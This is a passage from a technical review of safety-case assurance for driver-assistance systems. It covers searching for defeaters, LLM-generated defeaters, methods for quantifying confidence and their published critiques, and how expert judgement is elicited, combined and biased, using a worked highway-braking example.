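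The most striking account of defeaters came from a participant whose team had already written a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first tried to doubt its own argument systematically, it found about 25 problems it had missed, about 12 of which were not easy to fix. This is one person's recollection, and another kind of fresh review might have found some of the same problems. But the account does show that a team can produce safety cases regularly and still miss serious weaknesses.

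Participants complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Some other safety analyses have criteria for completeness, but reviewers can always think of another doubt. As with the search for unknown hazards, a team could partly solve this by stopping when several new reviewers in a row raise only doubts already on record. The reviewers would need different backgrounds, because a group of camera specialists might all miss a problem with the radar.

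Only six participants said they had used confidence assessment results to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers, customers or other stakeholders. The questions were open-ended, so others may have used the results for deployment decisions without mentioning it. Even so, a manufacturer would be wise to decide before the review which findings would delay a release.

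Participants who used checklists often took them from standards such as UL 4600, usually to check that the safety case addressed every topic. A checklist also helps inexperienced reviewers and gives the review a definite end, which a search for defeaters lacks. But it can turn a performance-based standard back into a prescriptive one. For example, the highway team could cite its 500 radar tests to tick off an item on whether the engineers have considered errors common to several sensors. Adler and Klaes make a similar point about audits, where an auditor can check every document a standard requires even though no one has stated why those documents demonstrate safety. A checklist works better as a first pass, after which reviewers try to write at least one defeater for each important topic.

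### Language models that generate defeaters

Reviewing a large case is slow, and 13 of the 19 practitioners named extra effort as a barrier to assessing confidence. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to suggest defeaters, as *CoDefeater* (2024) did in two case studies. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) called such methods promising but limited in coverage and still reliant on human judgement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) used language models to review the case itself.

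*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examines 171 defeaters that a language model generated for two real safety cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In an earlier study, two human reviewers had scored how well each defeater stated the flaw, its location in the argument and the reason it mattered. One cruise control defeater was that engineers may be unable to predict or prevent failures in a "black box" system that uses radar and machine learning if they do not know how it works inside. The reviewers gave it the top score for its reason but zero for location, because it did not identify the claim it challenged.

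The two reviewers often disagreed, sometimes about as much as they would by chance. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier on defeaters the reviewers had agreed about, and its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.84. The classifier is useful for sorting a long list, but it learned to predict the reviewers' scores, so the result does not show that the highly rated defeaters exposed real faults. The defeaters date from 2024, and current models might well write better ones.

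Rohlinger and colleagues attribute a more basic criticism to Patrick Graydon, that these studies treat hazards and failure conditions as defeaters, although they differ from flaws in an argument. For the highway team, a model might list fog, dirty lenses and software bugs, which all belong in an ordinary hazard analysis, but fail to flag that the engineers multiplied two error rates that rise together. A model can also generate hundreds of doubts in minutes, and under Assurance 2.0 someone has to resolve or accept each one that could change the conclusion.

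## Putting a number on confidence

A safety claim can involve two different probabilities. Suppose the highway system's engineers are 99 per cent confident that the car brakes falsely in at most one in 10,000 encounters with an overhead sign that has low sun behind it. The one in 10,000 describes how the car behaves, and the 99 per cent describes how much the engineers know about that behaviour. More testing can raise their confidence without making the car safer, and a better camera can make the car safer before anyone has evidence of it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, accordingly describe evidence as supporting a claim at a particular level of confidence.

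The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s shows the effect of leaving the second probability unstated. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), the reactor's software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail on at most one in 10,000 demands, or occasions when it has to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A wider review found that one in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware system, and the regulators accepted that.

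Later tests supported the weaker figure, one in 1,000, at high confidence. But at the time of the decision, nobody had made clear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. The decision seems to have rested partly on the idea that reasonable confidence in one in 10,000 made it safe to treat one in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when that inference is valid.

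### What 99 per cent confidence supports

Call the claimed failure probability y and the doubt about the claim x, so that the expert's confidence is 1 − x. The expert is willing to say nothing else. In the worst case consistent with that statement, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is true, and the system fails on every demand if the claim is false. The chance of failure on a random demand is therefore at most

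(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For 99 per cent confidence in one in 10,000, the doubt x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, which gives a bound of 0.0101, or about one in 99. Almost all of the bound comes from the doubt, so a claim of one in a million at the same confidence would still give about one in 100. To justify a bound of one in 1,000, the engineers would need 99.91 per cent confidence in one in 10,000.

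The worst case is hard to believe for the highway system, since a car that braked at every sign would fail early in testing. Even a few clean encounters rule it out. Using the formula Bishop and colleagues derive for this situation, the bound in the example falls to 0.0026 after one clean encounter, 0.00045 after ten and 0.00017 after 50, so ten are enough to support a claim of one in 1,000.

Ten encounters were enough only because the expert started at 99 per cent. An expert who started at 90 per cent would have a bound of about 0.0038 after the same ten encounters, nearly four times the limit. The calculation is related to the conservative Bayesian inference used earlier for test hours and shares its weakness of depending on the initial confidence. It also assumes that the encounters are representative and that the testers notice every failure.

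The bound never falls below y, however many clean demands the engineers record, unless the expert also gives some probability that the system cannot fail. In one of the paper's examples, an expert is 99 per cent confident in a failure probability of 0.0005. After 1,000 clean demands, the bound is 0.000504. If the expert had also given a 50 per cent chance that the system could not fail, the bound would be 0.000189. An expert might defend such a belief for a simple shutdown system with a mathematical proof that its software is correct, but would struggle to defend it for a neural network that interprets camera images.

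The bound applies to a single demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using it to calculate the chance of surviving many. A 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate of one in 10,000 guarantees the highway system about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 signs without false braking. Raising 1 − 0.0101 to the power of 1,000 wrongly suggests that it has almost no chance. That calculation treats the 1 per cent doubt as a new risk at every sign, but the claim holds either for all 1,000 signs or for none.

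### One argument, four methods

A safety case contains many claims, so researchers have proposed methods for combining confidence in the sub-claims into confidence in the top claim. The earlier obstacle detector argument is small enough to use for comparing these methods. Its top claim sets a limit on hard braking caused by false obstacle reports. The camera claim sets a limit on how often the network makes such reports, and the radar claim on how often the radar confirms them. The assessor's figures below are invented.

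A Bayesian network is a diagram of claims joined by arrows, with a table giving the probability of each claim for every combination of the claims that feed into it. The assessor is 95 per cent confident in the camera claim and 90 per cent confident in the radar claim. The assessor also judges that the top claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true if both sub-claims are true, 20 per cent if only one is, and none if both are false. The 20 per cent allows for one sensor being good enough to make up for the other. If the sub-claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is

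0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 + (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) × 0.20 = 0.87

If both sub-claims rely on the same test equipment, the assessor can add the equipment to the diagram, with an arrow to each. The drawback of this flexibility is that the table doubles in size with each additional sub-claim.

A single probability does not distinguish an assessor with strong evidence on both sides from one with hardly any. Dempster–Shafer theory separates the two by dividing an assessment into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose the assessor gives the camera claim 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, and the radar claim 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. If the top claim requires both sub-claims and the assessments are independent, belief in it is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Disbelief is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.07, the chance that the evidence counts against at least one sub-claim. The remaining 0.21 is uncertainty, so the top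 claim's probability could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.93.

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, uses the same three numbers and adds a base rate, the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. The claim's probability is its belief plus the base rate times its uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, the camera claim has a probability of 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.94 and the radar claim 0.875, and their product is 0.82. Engineers can also derive the three numbers from experience. If 18 comparable claims have all turned out to be true, the usual formula gives a belief of 18/20 and an uncertainty of 2/20.

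Baconian counts, named after Francis Bacon, avoid probability. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein use them in eliminative argumentation, where the assessor lists the doubts about each claim and counts how many the engineers have resolved. If the camera claim and the radar claim each have five doubts, and the engineers have resolved four for each claim, the result is 8 of 10. This is not a probability of 0.8, because the two remaining doubts could be trivial or fatal. The count also changes with the wording. If the engineers split one resolved doubt about metal structures into separate doubts about signs, bridges and gantries, 8 of 10 becomes 10 of 12 without any new evidence.

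| Method | Camera claim | Radar claim | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Dempster–Shafer (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) | 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.72, 0.07, 0.21 |
| Subjective logic, base rate 0.5 | 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Baconian count | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 |

The evidence is the same in each case, and the inputs are compatible, since 0.95 and 0.90 lie within the ranges that the Dempster–Shafer figures allow. Yet a manufacturer that required confidence of at least 0.85 would release the car based on the Bayesian network's result but hold it back based on the subjective logic result.

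### Twenty claims at 99 per cent

Larger arguments produce lower confidence figures. If a top claim needs 20 independent sub-claims to be true and the assessor is 99 per cent confident in each, confidence in the top claim is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. With 100 sub-claims, it is about 0.37. A team that documents its assumptions thoroughly can therefore get a lower figure than a team that leaves most of them out.

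The sub-claims in a real safety case are rarely independent, because the same people often support them with the same recordings and tools. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) add up the doubts instead, a more cautious calculation that does not need independence. Twenty doubts of 0.01 make 0.20, so confidence is at least 0.80. At the other extreme, if all 20 doubts had a single cause, such as a fault in the recording equipment, confidence would be 0.99. Multiplying the 20 confidences gives 0.82, which is close to the bottom of that range, so when doubts have shared causes, multiplying usually understates how confident the engineers should be.

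The error goes the other way when engineers offer two lines of evidence for the same claim. Suppose simulation and track tests each leave a doubt of 0.1 about the radar. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both are misleading is only 0.01. If both used the same faulty model of how signs reflect radar, that chance could still be 0.1. Reviewers should therefore question independence most closely where a team claims credit for several kinds of evidence.

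In their original account of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended multiplying confidence in independent sub-claims and adding doubts when an argument step was not deductive. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both give very low figures for the top claim and reflect little of the argument's structure. Their new method uses different formulas depending on why a claim has several sub-claims. For example, if the sub-claims address the same concern in different ways, confidence can rise from one level of the argument to the next. Assessors apply the method only after they have judged the argument to be logically sound, so a good score cannot compensate for a gap in the reasoning.

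### Implausible results

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 techniques from 15 papers for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches such as subjective logic, and one used weighted averages. The researchers reproduced the published examples for ten of the techniques, but the papers on the other two contained no worked example they could replicate.

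They then varied the examples, keeping the original weights and rules where possible, and obtained implausible results from nine of the ten techniques. They could not build a fair test from the tenth technique's example. One variation used a Dempster–Shafer technique and an argument that a system was safe because engineers had dealt with each of its hazards:

| Argument | Sufficiency of the top claim |
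|---|---|
| 21 hazards, with reasonable evidence for all | 0.80 |
| 21 hazards, with very poor evidence for one | 0.77 |
| The same system and poor evidence, with 19 of the hazards described as one | 0.08 |

In the second row, the evidence for one hazard had a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.90, but the good evidence for the other hazards hid the problem. In the third row, the engineers only divided up the hazards differently, yet the argument went from acceptable to unacceptable. The original example gave every hazard equal weight, which a defender could blame for these results, but Graydon and Holloway point out that the papers explain how to choose weights only through such examples.

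Graydon and Holloway found different problems in other techniques. In one Bayesian network, they reduced confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. Another network treated the frequency and severity of failures separately, so it gave the same result whether a system's most frequent failures were its mildest or its worst. A third technique used a questionnaire about the people who had compiled a list of hazards. It could produce very high confidence even for two completely incompetent engineers, provided they worked independently, attended the workshops and had well-documented records.

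The evidence for the techniques was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed sample arguments, and the technique's results differed from their answers by about as much as the students' answers varied when they repeated the task. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same answers to set up the technique. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the experts had only seen a presentation about it.

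Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique could fail on some counterexamples and still be accurate enough on average, but they argue that its proponents have to demonstrate this. Proponents could test whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments about the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids the counterexamples. Avoiding them is useful, but it does not show whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

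### The work involved

Some of the techniques also looked impractical for full-sized safety cases. One required analysts to complete a pattern with at least 51 elements for each item of evidence, and none of the papers contained data on how the work grew with the size of the argument. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) have since estimated this growth for three methods. They chose a Bayesian network method that Graydon and Holloway had also examined, a Dempster–Shafer method and their own method, Certus. Certus users describe belief in words such as "low" or "certain" and write rules for combining the levels.

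Diemert and Weber counted the decisions an analyst would have to make in a model safety case, rather than timing analysts at work. The model was a regular tree of claims, with its size based on six published arguments that averaged 370 elements. The worst case assumes the analyst sets every value by hand, while the average case assumes software supplies sensible defaults for four in five steps of the argument.

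| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

These figures are for a tree of about 350 elements. Certus needs so many decisions in the worst case because the analyst would write a separate rule for every combination of its nine belief levels.

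The hours are much less certain than the decision counts. Diemert and Weber intuitively chose to allow five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about combining claims. The judgements about evidence account for 11 of the Bayesian network's 14 hours. If each of these judgements took half an hour, which seems more realistic for one about 10,000 hours of camera recordings, the total would be about 69 hours. Diemert and Weber were also evaluating their own method, and its one-hour advantage over the Bayesian network is far too small to be meaningful.

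Even 69 hours is little compared with a year of road tests, though a manufacturer that updates its software every month would have to repeat much of the work. A stronger objection than effort is the lack of evidence that these methods give the right results, and the analysis did not examine whether they do.

### Whether 0.82 is enough

A manager deciding whether to release a system has no accepted way of knowing whether a confidence figure of 0.82 is far too low, just enough or plenty. Graydon and Holloway found that few of the papers explained how to turn a figure into a decision. This may be one reason only two of the 19 practitioners in the interview study described earlier had applied a quantitative method to a real system.

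A confidence figure does not show how wrong the claim might be. Suppose the highway engineers are 82 per cent confident that the car brakes falsely at most once in 100,000 hours. If the true rate would otherwise be twice that limit, the expected rate is at most 1.2 times the limit, and the doubt hardly matters. If it would otherwise be once in 100 hours, the expected rate could be 180 times the limit. With the same 82 per cent confidence, the engineers could justify releasing the car in the first case but not in the second.

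Bloomfield and Rushby reply that leaving confidence unquantified has its own dangers. They cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. A manager who approves a release on "high confidence" has accepted some doubt, but nobody else can tell how much. Standards offer little help, according to Bishop and colleagues. For example, the industrial standard IEC 61508 sets failure rates for its safety integrity levels but no required level of confidence that a system achieves them.

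This reply justifies asking assessors what they mean, but it does not make their numbers accurate. Graydon and Holloway warn that readers may trust a calculated figure more than a verbal judgement based on equally little evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger themselves, citing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

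The numbers are easier to defend as a guide to where a team should work next. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of presentation slides, recommends keeping numerical doubt out of overall decisions and using it to help assessors track an argument's strong and weak parts. In the Bayesian network for the obstacle detector, raising confidence in the radar claim from 0.90 to 0.99 would raise confidence in the top claim from 0.87 to 0.93, while raising confidence in the camera claim from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise it only to 0.89. The next tests should therefore be on the radar, unless they would cost far more. For this purpose, the assessor mainly needs to identify the weaker claim correctly, and the exact figures matter much less.

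Assessors have to look at each branch, because the confidence figure for the top claim can hide a weak branch, as it did for the system with 21 hazards. They can also vary doubtful inputs to see which change the result. If an assessor assumes that the hazard analysis is worthless and confidence in the top claim barely changes, something is wrong with the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use the figures to decide how much evidence to collect for parts of a system that pose different levels of risk. A manufacturer might accept more doubt about a function that dims the dashboard than about one that applies the brakes, and the figures help it check that it is collecting less evidence only where the risk is lower.

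Engineers can also reasonably use these figures to compare software versions, provided the structure of the argument and the method stay the same. If confidence in the radar claim drops from 0.90 to 0.70 after an update because half the old tests no longer apply, the engineers know which tests to repeat. But if they have also reorganised the list of hazards, that alone may explain the change in the overall figure.

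## What expert judgement contributes and how far it can be trusted

Expert judgement is a qualified person's assessment of a question that data or rules do not settle. All the calculations of confidence in the highway system's safety case started from such judgements. For example, the assessor's 90 per cent confidence in the radar claim did not come from a test. Gleirscher, Kugele and Linker (2018), in *SCAV'18*, a workshop report on autonomous vehicles, write that safety cases typically represent the judgements of expert committees, and that uncertainty from those judgements can enter through both the evidence and the reasoning.

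### Judgements that facts can correct

The highway system's safety case depends on judgement at many points, and later experience can correct some of these judgements far more easily than others:

| Judgement | What could show that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Which hazards to analyse | A hazard nobody listed appears on the road, though its absence never proves the list complete |
| Whether severity is zero, or other drivers can generally control the situation | Track tests and crash reports |
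| How often another car is close behind | Sensor data from the first months of sales |
| How often the driver behind cannot avoid a collision | Collisions and near misses, once there are enough of them |
| Whether the test routes represent customers' roads | A comparison of test logs with fleet data |
| How confident the engineers should be before road testing | Almost nothing, for a single system |
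| Whether a doubt about the argument is closed | A failure of the kind the doubt described |

The engineers who estimated how often another car follows closely will soon learn how accurate they were, but those who estimated the rate of serious injuries may never find out. A fleet exactly at the limit would have one such injury every ten years, and the software would change many times in between.

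This difference is central to *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), which reviews research from several disciplines on whether experts can estimate the risk of major accidents. Experience builds expertise only when the task gives clear feedback. When nobody will ever learn the true failure rate, an expert who states a probability of failure is in practice endorsing the design and the development process.

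Rae and Alexander cite a study in which insurance underwriters estimated mortality risks, which they dealt with at work, only slightly better than lay people did. Experts lose this advantage when the answer won't be known until later, but they still give narrower ranges than lay people. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only where experts understand the local causal mechanism well.

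A brake engineer can estimate a car's stopping distance on a wet road fairly well because a few physical laws govern it, but has no comparable basis for estimating how often a neural network will mistake a flickering shadow for an obstacle. A safety case that labels both estimates "expert judgement" obscures how much more reliable the first one is.

### How far engineers agree

If experts give very different answers to the same question, most of them must be wrong, though agreement would not show that they are right. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tested agreement among 12 automotive practitioners, eight of whom described themselves as functional safety specialists. The participants, in three groups of four, rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In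 one, the pod hit a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked unintentionally.

The groups used the ISO 26262 scale, which runs from QM (ordinary quality management is enough) through A, B and C to D. They had 25 minutes for each of four rounds. The researchers moved participants between groups after the first and third rounds, and handed out rules for rating severity and controllability before the third round.

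| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | no | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | yes | three different levels | three different levels |
| 4 | yes | still no agreement | A, A, A |

The agreement in the last cell is weaker than it looks. One group rated the possible injuries as severe while the other two rated them as light or moderate, and differences in the other ratings happened to offset this difference. The researchers wrote no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class, but those ratings also varied widely.

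The experiment had 12 participants and two events, so it cannot show how often engineers disagree in general. Khastgir and colleagues attribute part of the variation to the short descriptions, which left participants to fill in details such as the type of collision, though real hazard descriptions also leave out details.

A larger experiment with industrial machinery produced a similar spread. In *From risks to requirements*, Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015) asked individuals and small groups to rate 18 hazards, nine involving mobile work machines and nine involving a robot. They could compare the answers for the work machines with examples in published standards. Only about a quarter of the 169 answers under one rating method matched the standard's level, and the answers for two of the nine hazards covered the whole scale.

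For one work machine hazard, unexpected braking by a tractor loader, the standard treated the risk as low enough to need no safety function, but analysts rated it at the third or fourth of five levels in 17 of 19 answers. The analysts were not necessarily wrong, since the standards' examples are not binding and the analysts spent only about 40 minutes on all nine hazards. Malm and colleagues also found that answers matched the standard more often when the hazard description was easier to read, with a correlation of 0.90 across the nine work machine hazards. Writing hazard descriptions more clearly may therefore improve agreement as much as using a better rating method.

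ISO 21448 requires only yes-or-no decisions about severity and controllability, so engineers should disagree less often about those than about ratings on the ISO 26262 scales. But calculating test hours requires finer judgements than the scales do. One ISO 26262 controllability class covers every situation in which at least 90 but fewer than 99 per cent of people can avoid harm. Two engineers could agree on this class but arrive at test targets that differ by a factor of five, because one believes that 10 per cent of following drivers would crash and the other believes that 2 per cent would.

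Bloomfield and colleagues studied how experts directly estimate a failure probability. They gave 12 experts from several European countries a 20-minute presentation on a safety function from a nuclear research project. The experts individually requested further information, heard everything the others had requested, and then discussed their decisions. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 per cent confident that it belonged in safety integrity level 2 or better, meaning it would fail on fewer than one in 100 demands. Yet their judgements implied an average failure probability of one in 100, the upper limit for that level.

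The average is so high because the true failure probability could be much further above the most likely value than below it. Suppose an expert gives a 90 per cent chance that the failure probability is 0.003 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.073. The average is 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.073 = 0.01, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the unlikely bad case. A manager who hears only "most likely 0.003" would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three. The experiment does not show which experts were right, because nobody knew the true failure probability. But a manager would need to know why three of them disagreed so strongly, and an average over all 12 would hide that disagreement.

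### Structured elicitation

Cooke (2007) describes structured expert judgement as an attempt to apply transparent rules to expert advice so that it can be used as scientific data. He rejects agreement as its goal because experts reach agreement through the scientific method, which structured judgement cannot replace.

Suppose the highway system's manufacturer needs the probability that a following driver cannot avoid a collision after hard false braking. A structured elicitation might proceed as follows:

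1. A facilitator who has no stake in the answer writes a precise question, including the speed, the braking force, the gap between the cars and the state of the road.
2. Each expert privately gives a range that he or she is 90 per cent sure contains the true value, and only then a best estimate.
3. The experts explain their reasons to one another, and the facilitator makes sure that those with unusual estimates speak.
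4. Each expert privately revises the range and the best estimate.
5. The facilitator combines the estimates by a rule chosen in advance and keeps the individual answers.

The order in the second step matters because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. Precise wording also matters, because experts mean different things by phrases such as "medium likelihood".

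In an invented example, three experts give these answers:

| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate | Second 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic psychologist | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.40 |
| Brake engineer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Software engineer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |

Between the rounds, the psychologist points out that the drivers in the company's track trials knew the car ahead would brake. The brake engineer replies that many of the cars behind will have automatic emergency braking. Both change their estimates because of what they have learned from each other. The software engineer, who relied on the track trials, makes almost no change.

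Discussion improves an estimate only if it moves people towards the right answer. Rae and Alexander point out that people cannot recognise a correct risk estimate on hearing it, as they can the answer to a riddle, so a group may adopt the view of its most confident or senior member. Having the experts write down their revised estimates privately reduces that danger. They can also record why they still disagree, for later use in a procedure for dissent.

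Averaging has a firmer mathematical basis than discussion. The mean of the second estimates is 0.11. If the true value is 0.15, the three experts are off by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.12, or 0.07 on average, but their mean is off by 0.04 because high and low errors partly cancel. If the true value is 0.25, all three are too low, and the mean is off by 0.14, the same as the experts' average error. The mean's error is never larger than the experts' average error, but averaging cannot remove an error they all share. Averaging the estimates of three software engineers who had all relied on the same track trials would have gained almost nothing.

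In the forecasting research that Rae and Alexander reviewed, simple averages with equal weights were often the best way to combine estimates. They found no evidence that more elaborate methods, including Bayesian networks and fuzzy logic, produce more accurate risk forecasts. An earlier review of maritime accident research found more than 30 papers that fed expert opinions into Bayesian networks, but none provided evidence that this improved accuracy. An elaborate method may do harm by making the same guesses look more reliable. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted.

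Even a simple average can mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose three experts estimate that the car brakes falsely once in 1,000 hours, once in 100,000 hours and once in 10 million hours. The ordinary mean rate is about once in 3,000 hours and comes almost entirely from the first expert. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is once in 100,000 hours, so the choice of formula changes the answer by a factor of more than 30. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the percentage errors were very fat-tailed, meaning that a few were enormous. Adding more experts may then do little to stabilise an average. When estimates are this far apart, the manufacturer would do better to find out what the first expert knows than to choose a formula.

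### Cooke's classical model

Equal weighting gives an expert with a poor record as much influence as one with a good record. Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions, called seed questions, whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts do not. It mainly tests calibration. An expert is well calibrated if the true value falls within his or her 90 per cent confidence ranges about 90 per cent of the time.

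Suppose the software engineer gives 90 per cent ranges for ten test questions, and only four contain the true value. If a well-calibrated expert has a 0.9 chance of success on each question, independently of the others, the probability of four or fewer successes is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4, which is 0.00015

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly in only about one test in 7,000, so the software engineer's ranges are almost certainly too narrow.

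In a simplified version of the model, each expert's weight is proportional to this probability:

| Expert | Ranges containing the truth | Probability of doing this badly or worse | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic psychologist | 9 of 10 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Brake engineer | 8 of 10 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Software engineer | 4 of 10 | 0.00015 | almost 0 |

The weighted estimate is 0.71 × 0.20 + 0.29 × 0.10 = 0.17, compared with 0.11 for the simple average. In the earlier calculation, a probability of 0.1 required 300,000 test hours. The simple average would require 330,000 hours and the weighted estimate 513,000.

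In the simplified version, an expert could get a perfect score by giving uselessly wide ranges. In the full model, experts give three values for each question, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. A calibration score measures how well the true answers fit those percentages, an information score rewards narrow distributions, and each expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores.

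Ten questions are enough to reveal severe overconfidence but too few to separate experts who perform similarly. The psychologist has more than twice the brake engineer's weight because of a single question. If the brake engineer had got one more question right, their weights would have been equal and the combined estimate would have been 0.15.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list uses of the model in civil aviation safety, public health and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. These uses show that decision-makers found the model practical, but not that its estimates were accurate. Cross-validation tests accuracy more directly. Researchers calculate the weights from some of the test questions and check the combined forecast on the others, which guards against weights that merely fit the questions used to calculate them. Colson and Cooke applied cross-validation to 33 professional studies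 conducted after 2006. However, the questions used for checking also have known answers, so success on them does not settle whether the weights help with a question that nobody can check.

According to Rae and Alexander, Bolger and Rowe object that test questions mainly reward skill at expressing uncertainty, so a well-calibrated person who knows little could outweigh a real expert who is overconfident. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reflect calibration, and that there is no reason to think good calibration fails to carry over to the main question. The dispute has continued for 25 years, which Rae and Alexander take as a sign that convincing evidence is hard to obtain.

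The answer probably depends on how closely the test questions resemble the main one. The manufacturer can write good test questions about how following drivers behave by using its own unpublished data, such as how long drivers took to brake in a recent simulator trial. It has no comparable questions about how a new neural network will respond to conditions that nobody has recorded. Results from the previous network are the nearest substitute, but an expert who predicted that network's errors well may not do so for a network trained on different data. For new technology, it therefore seems sensible to use the test mainly to identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, and to give the rest equal weight.

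### Bias and competence

In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have demonstrated that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. The usual countermeasure is to search deliberately for defeaters. Diemert and colleagues cite several reports of practitioners using defeaters to counter the bias on real systems, in addition to the interviewee whose team found about 25 missed problems. These accounts show that the search finds problems, but not whether it finds more than another kind of review of the same length.

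Briefings can also bias experts. Rae and Alexander explain that people give too much weight to whatever a briefing describes in detail. If the highway team receives 40 pages on the camera and one on the radar, it will probably underestimate the radar's contribution to the risk. Letting experts request the information they want, as Bloomfield and colleagues did, can reduce this effect.

Some evidence suggests that answering practice questions and seeing the results reduces experts' systematic errors and overconfidence. But most of this research concerns questions that already have answers, so the benefit for forecasts of rare accidents is an assumption.

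Commercial pressure is harder to correct because everyone in the company may feel it. Khastgir and colleagues say the car industry is always driven towards lower integrity levels because higher ones make development more expensive. They call this an inherent bias that can make ratings inconsistent, but they did not test a remedy. In the highway example, the difference between 0.11 and 0.17 is 183,000 test hours. Completing those hours with a hundred cars, each driving ten hours a day, would delay the launch by six months.

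One countermeasure is to record all the estimates before anyone calculates what they imply for the schedule. This takes almost no effort, but experienced engineers may still guess the consequences. A stronger measure is for a separate team to repeat the analysis and look for biased assumptions. Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical for carmakers because it takes too much time and staff. That may be true of a complete hazard analysis, but the highway manufacturer could have a second team repeat the few estimates that determine most of its test hours. An independent review of the release decision adds another check.

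Narrow experience may go unnoticed because experts can sound equally sure inside and outside their own field. One group in Khastgir and colleagues' workshop said that participants from different cultures perceived severity and exposure differently. Seven of the nine practitioners and researchers interviewed by Cheng and colleagues recommended strengthening safety analysis by involving more stakeholders, including external reviewers. One advised including people who were not software developers. These recommendations are experienced opinion, not evidence that mixed teams make better judgements. They do fit the arithmetic of averaging, because people with different backgrounds are less likely to share the same error.

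Seniority is a poor way to choose the members of such a group. *Expertise and Expert Knowledge*, a page of conference abstracts from When Experts Disagree, describes a forecasting project which found that some people judge facts much better than others, but that this ability does not correlate with status in their field. The project also found that group deliberation substantially outperformed individual judgements. The abstract gives too little detail to show whether these findings would hold for rare car failures.

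Formal requirements offer little help with choosing experts either. Galaske, Farid and Bengler note in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* that the car industry's code of practice accepts expert reviews of whether drivers can control a situation, but sets no quantifiable requirements for them. A manufacturer can at least give its experts direct experience of what they are judging. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (2015), expert motorcyclists assessed three hazardous events in vehicle tests instead of relying on written descriptions, and explained the circumstances behind their ratings. The highway team could similarly have its experts drive on a closed track behind a car that brakes without warning.

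### What a record of a judgement should contain

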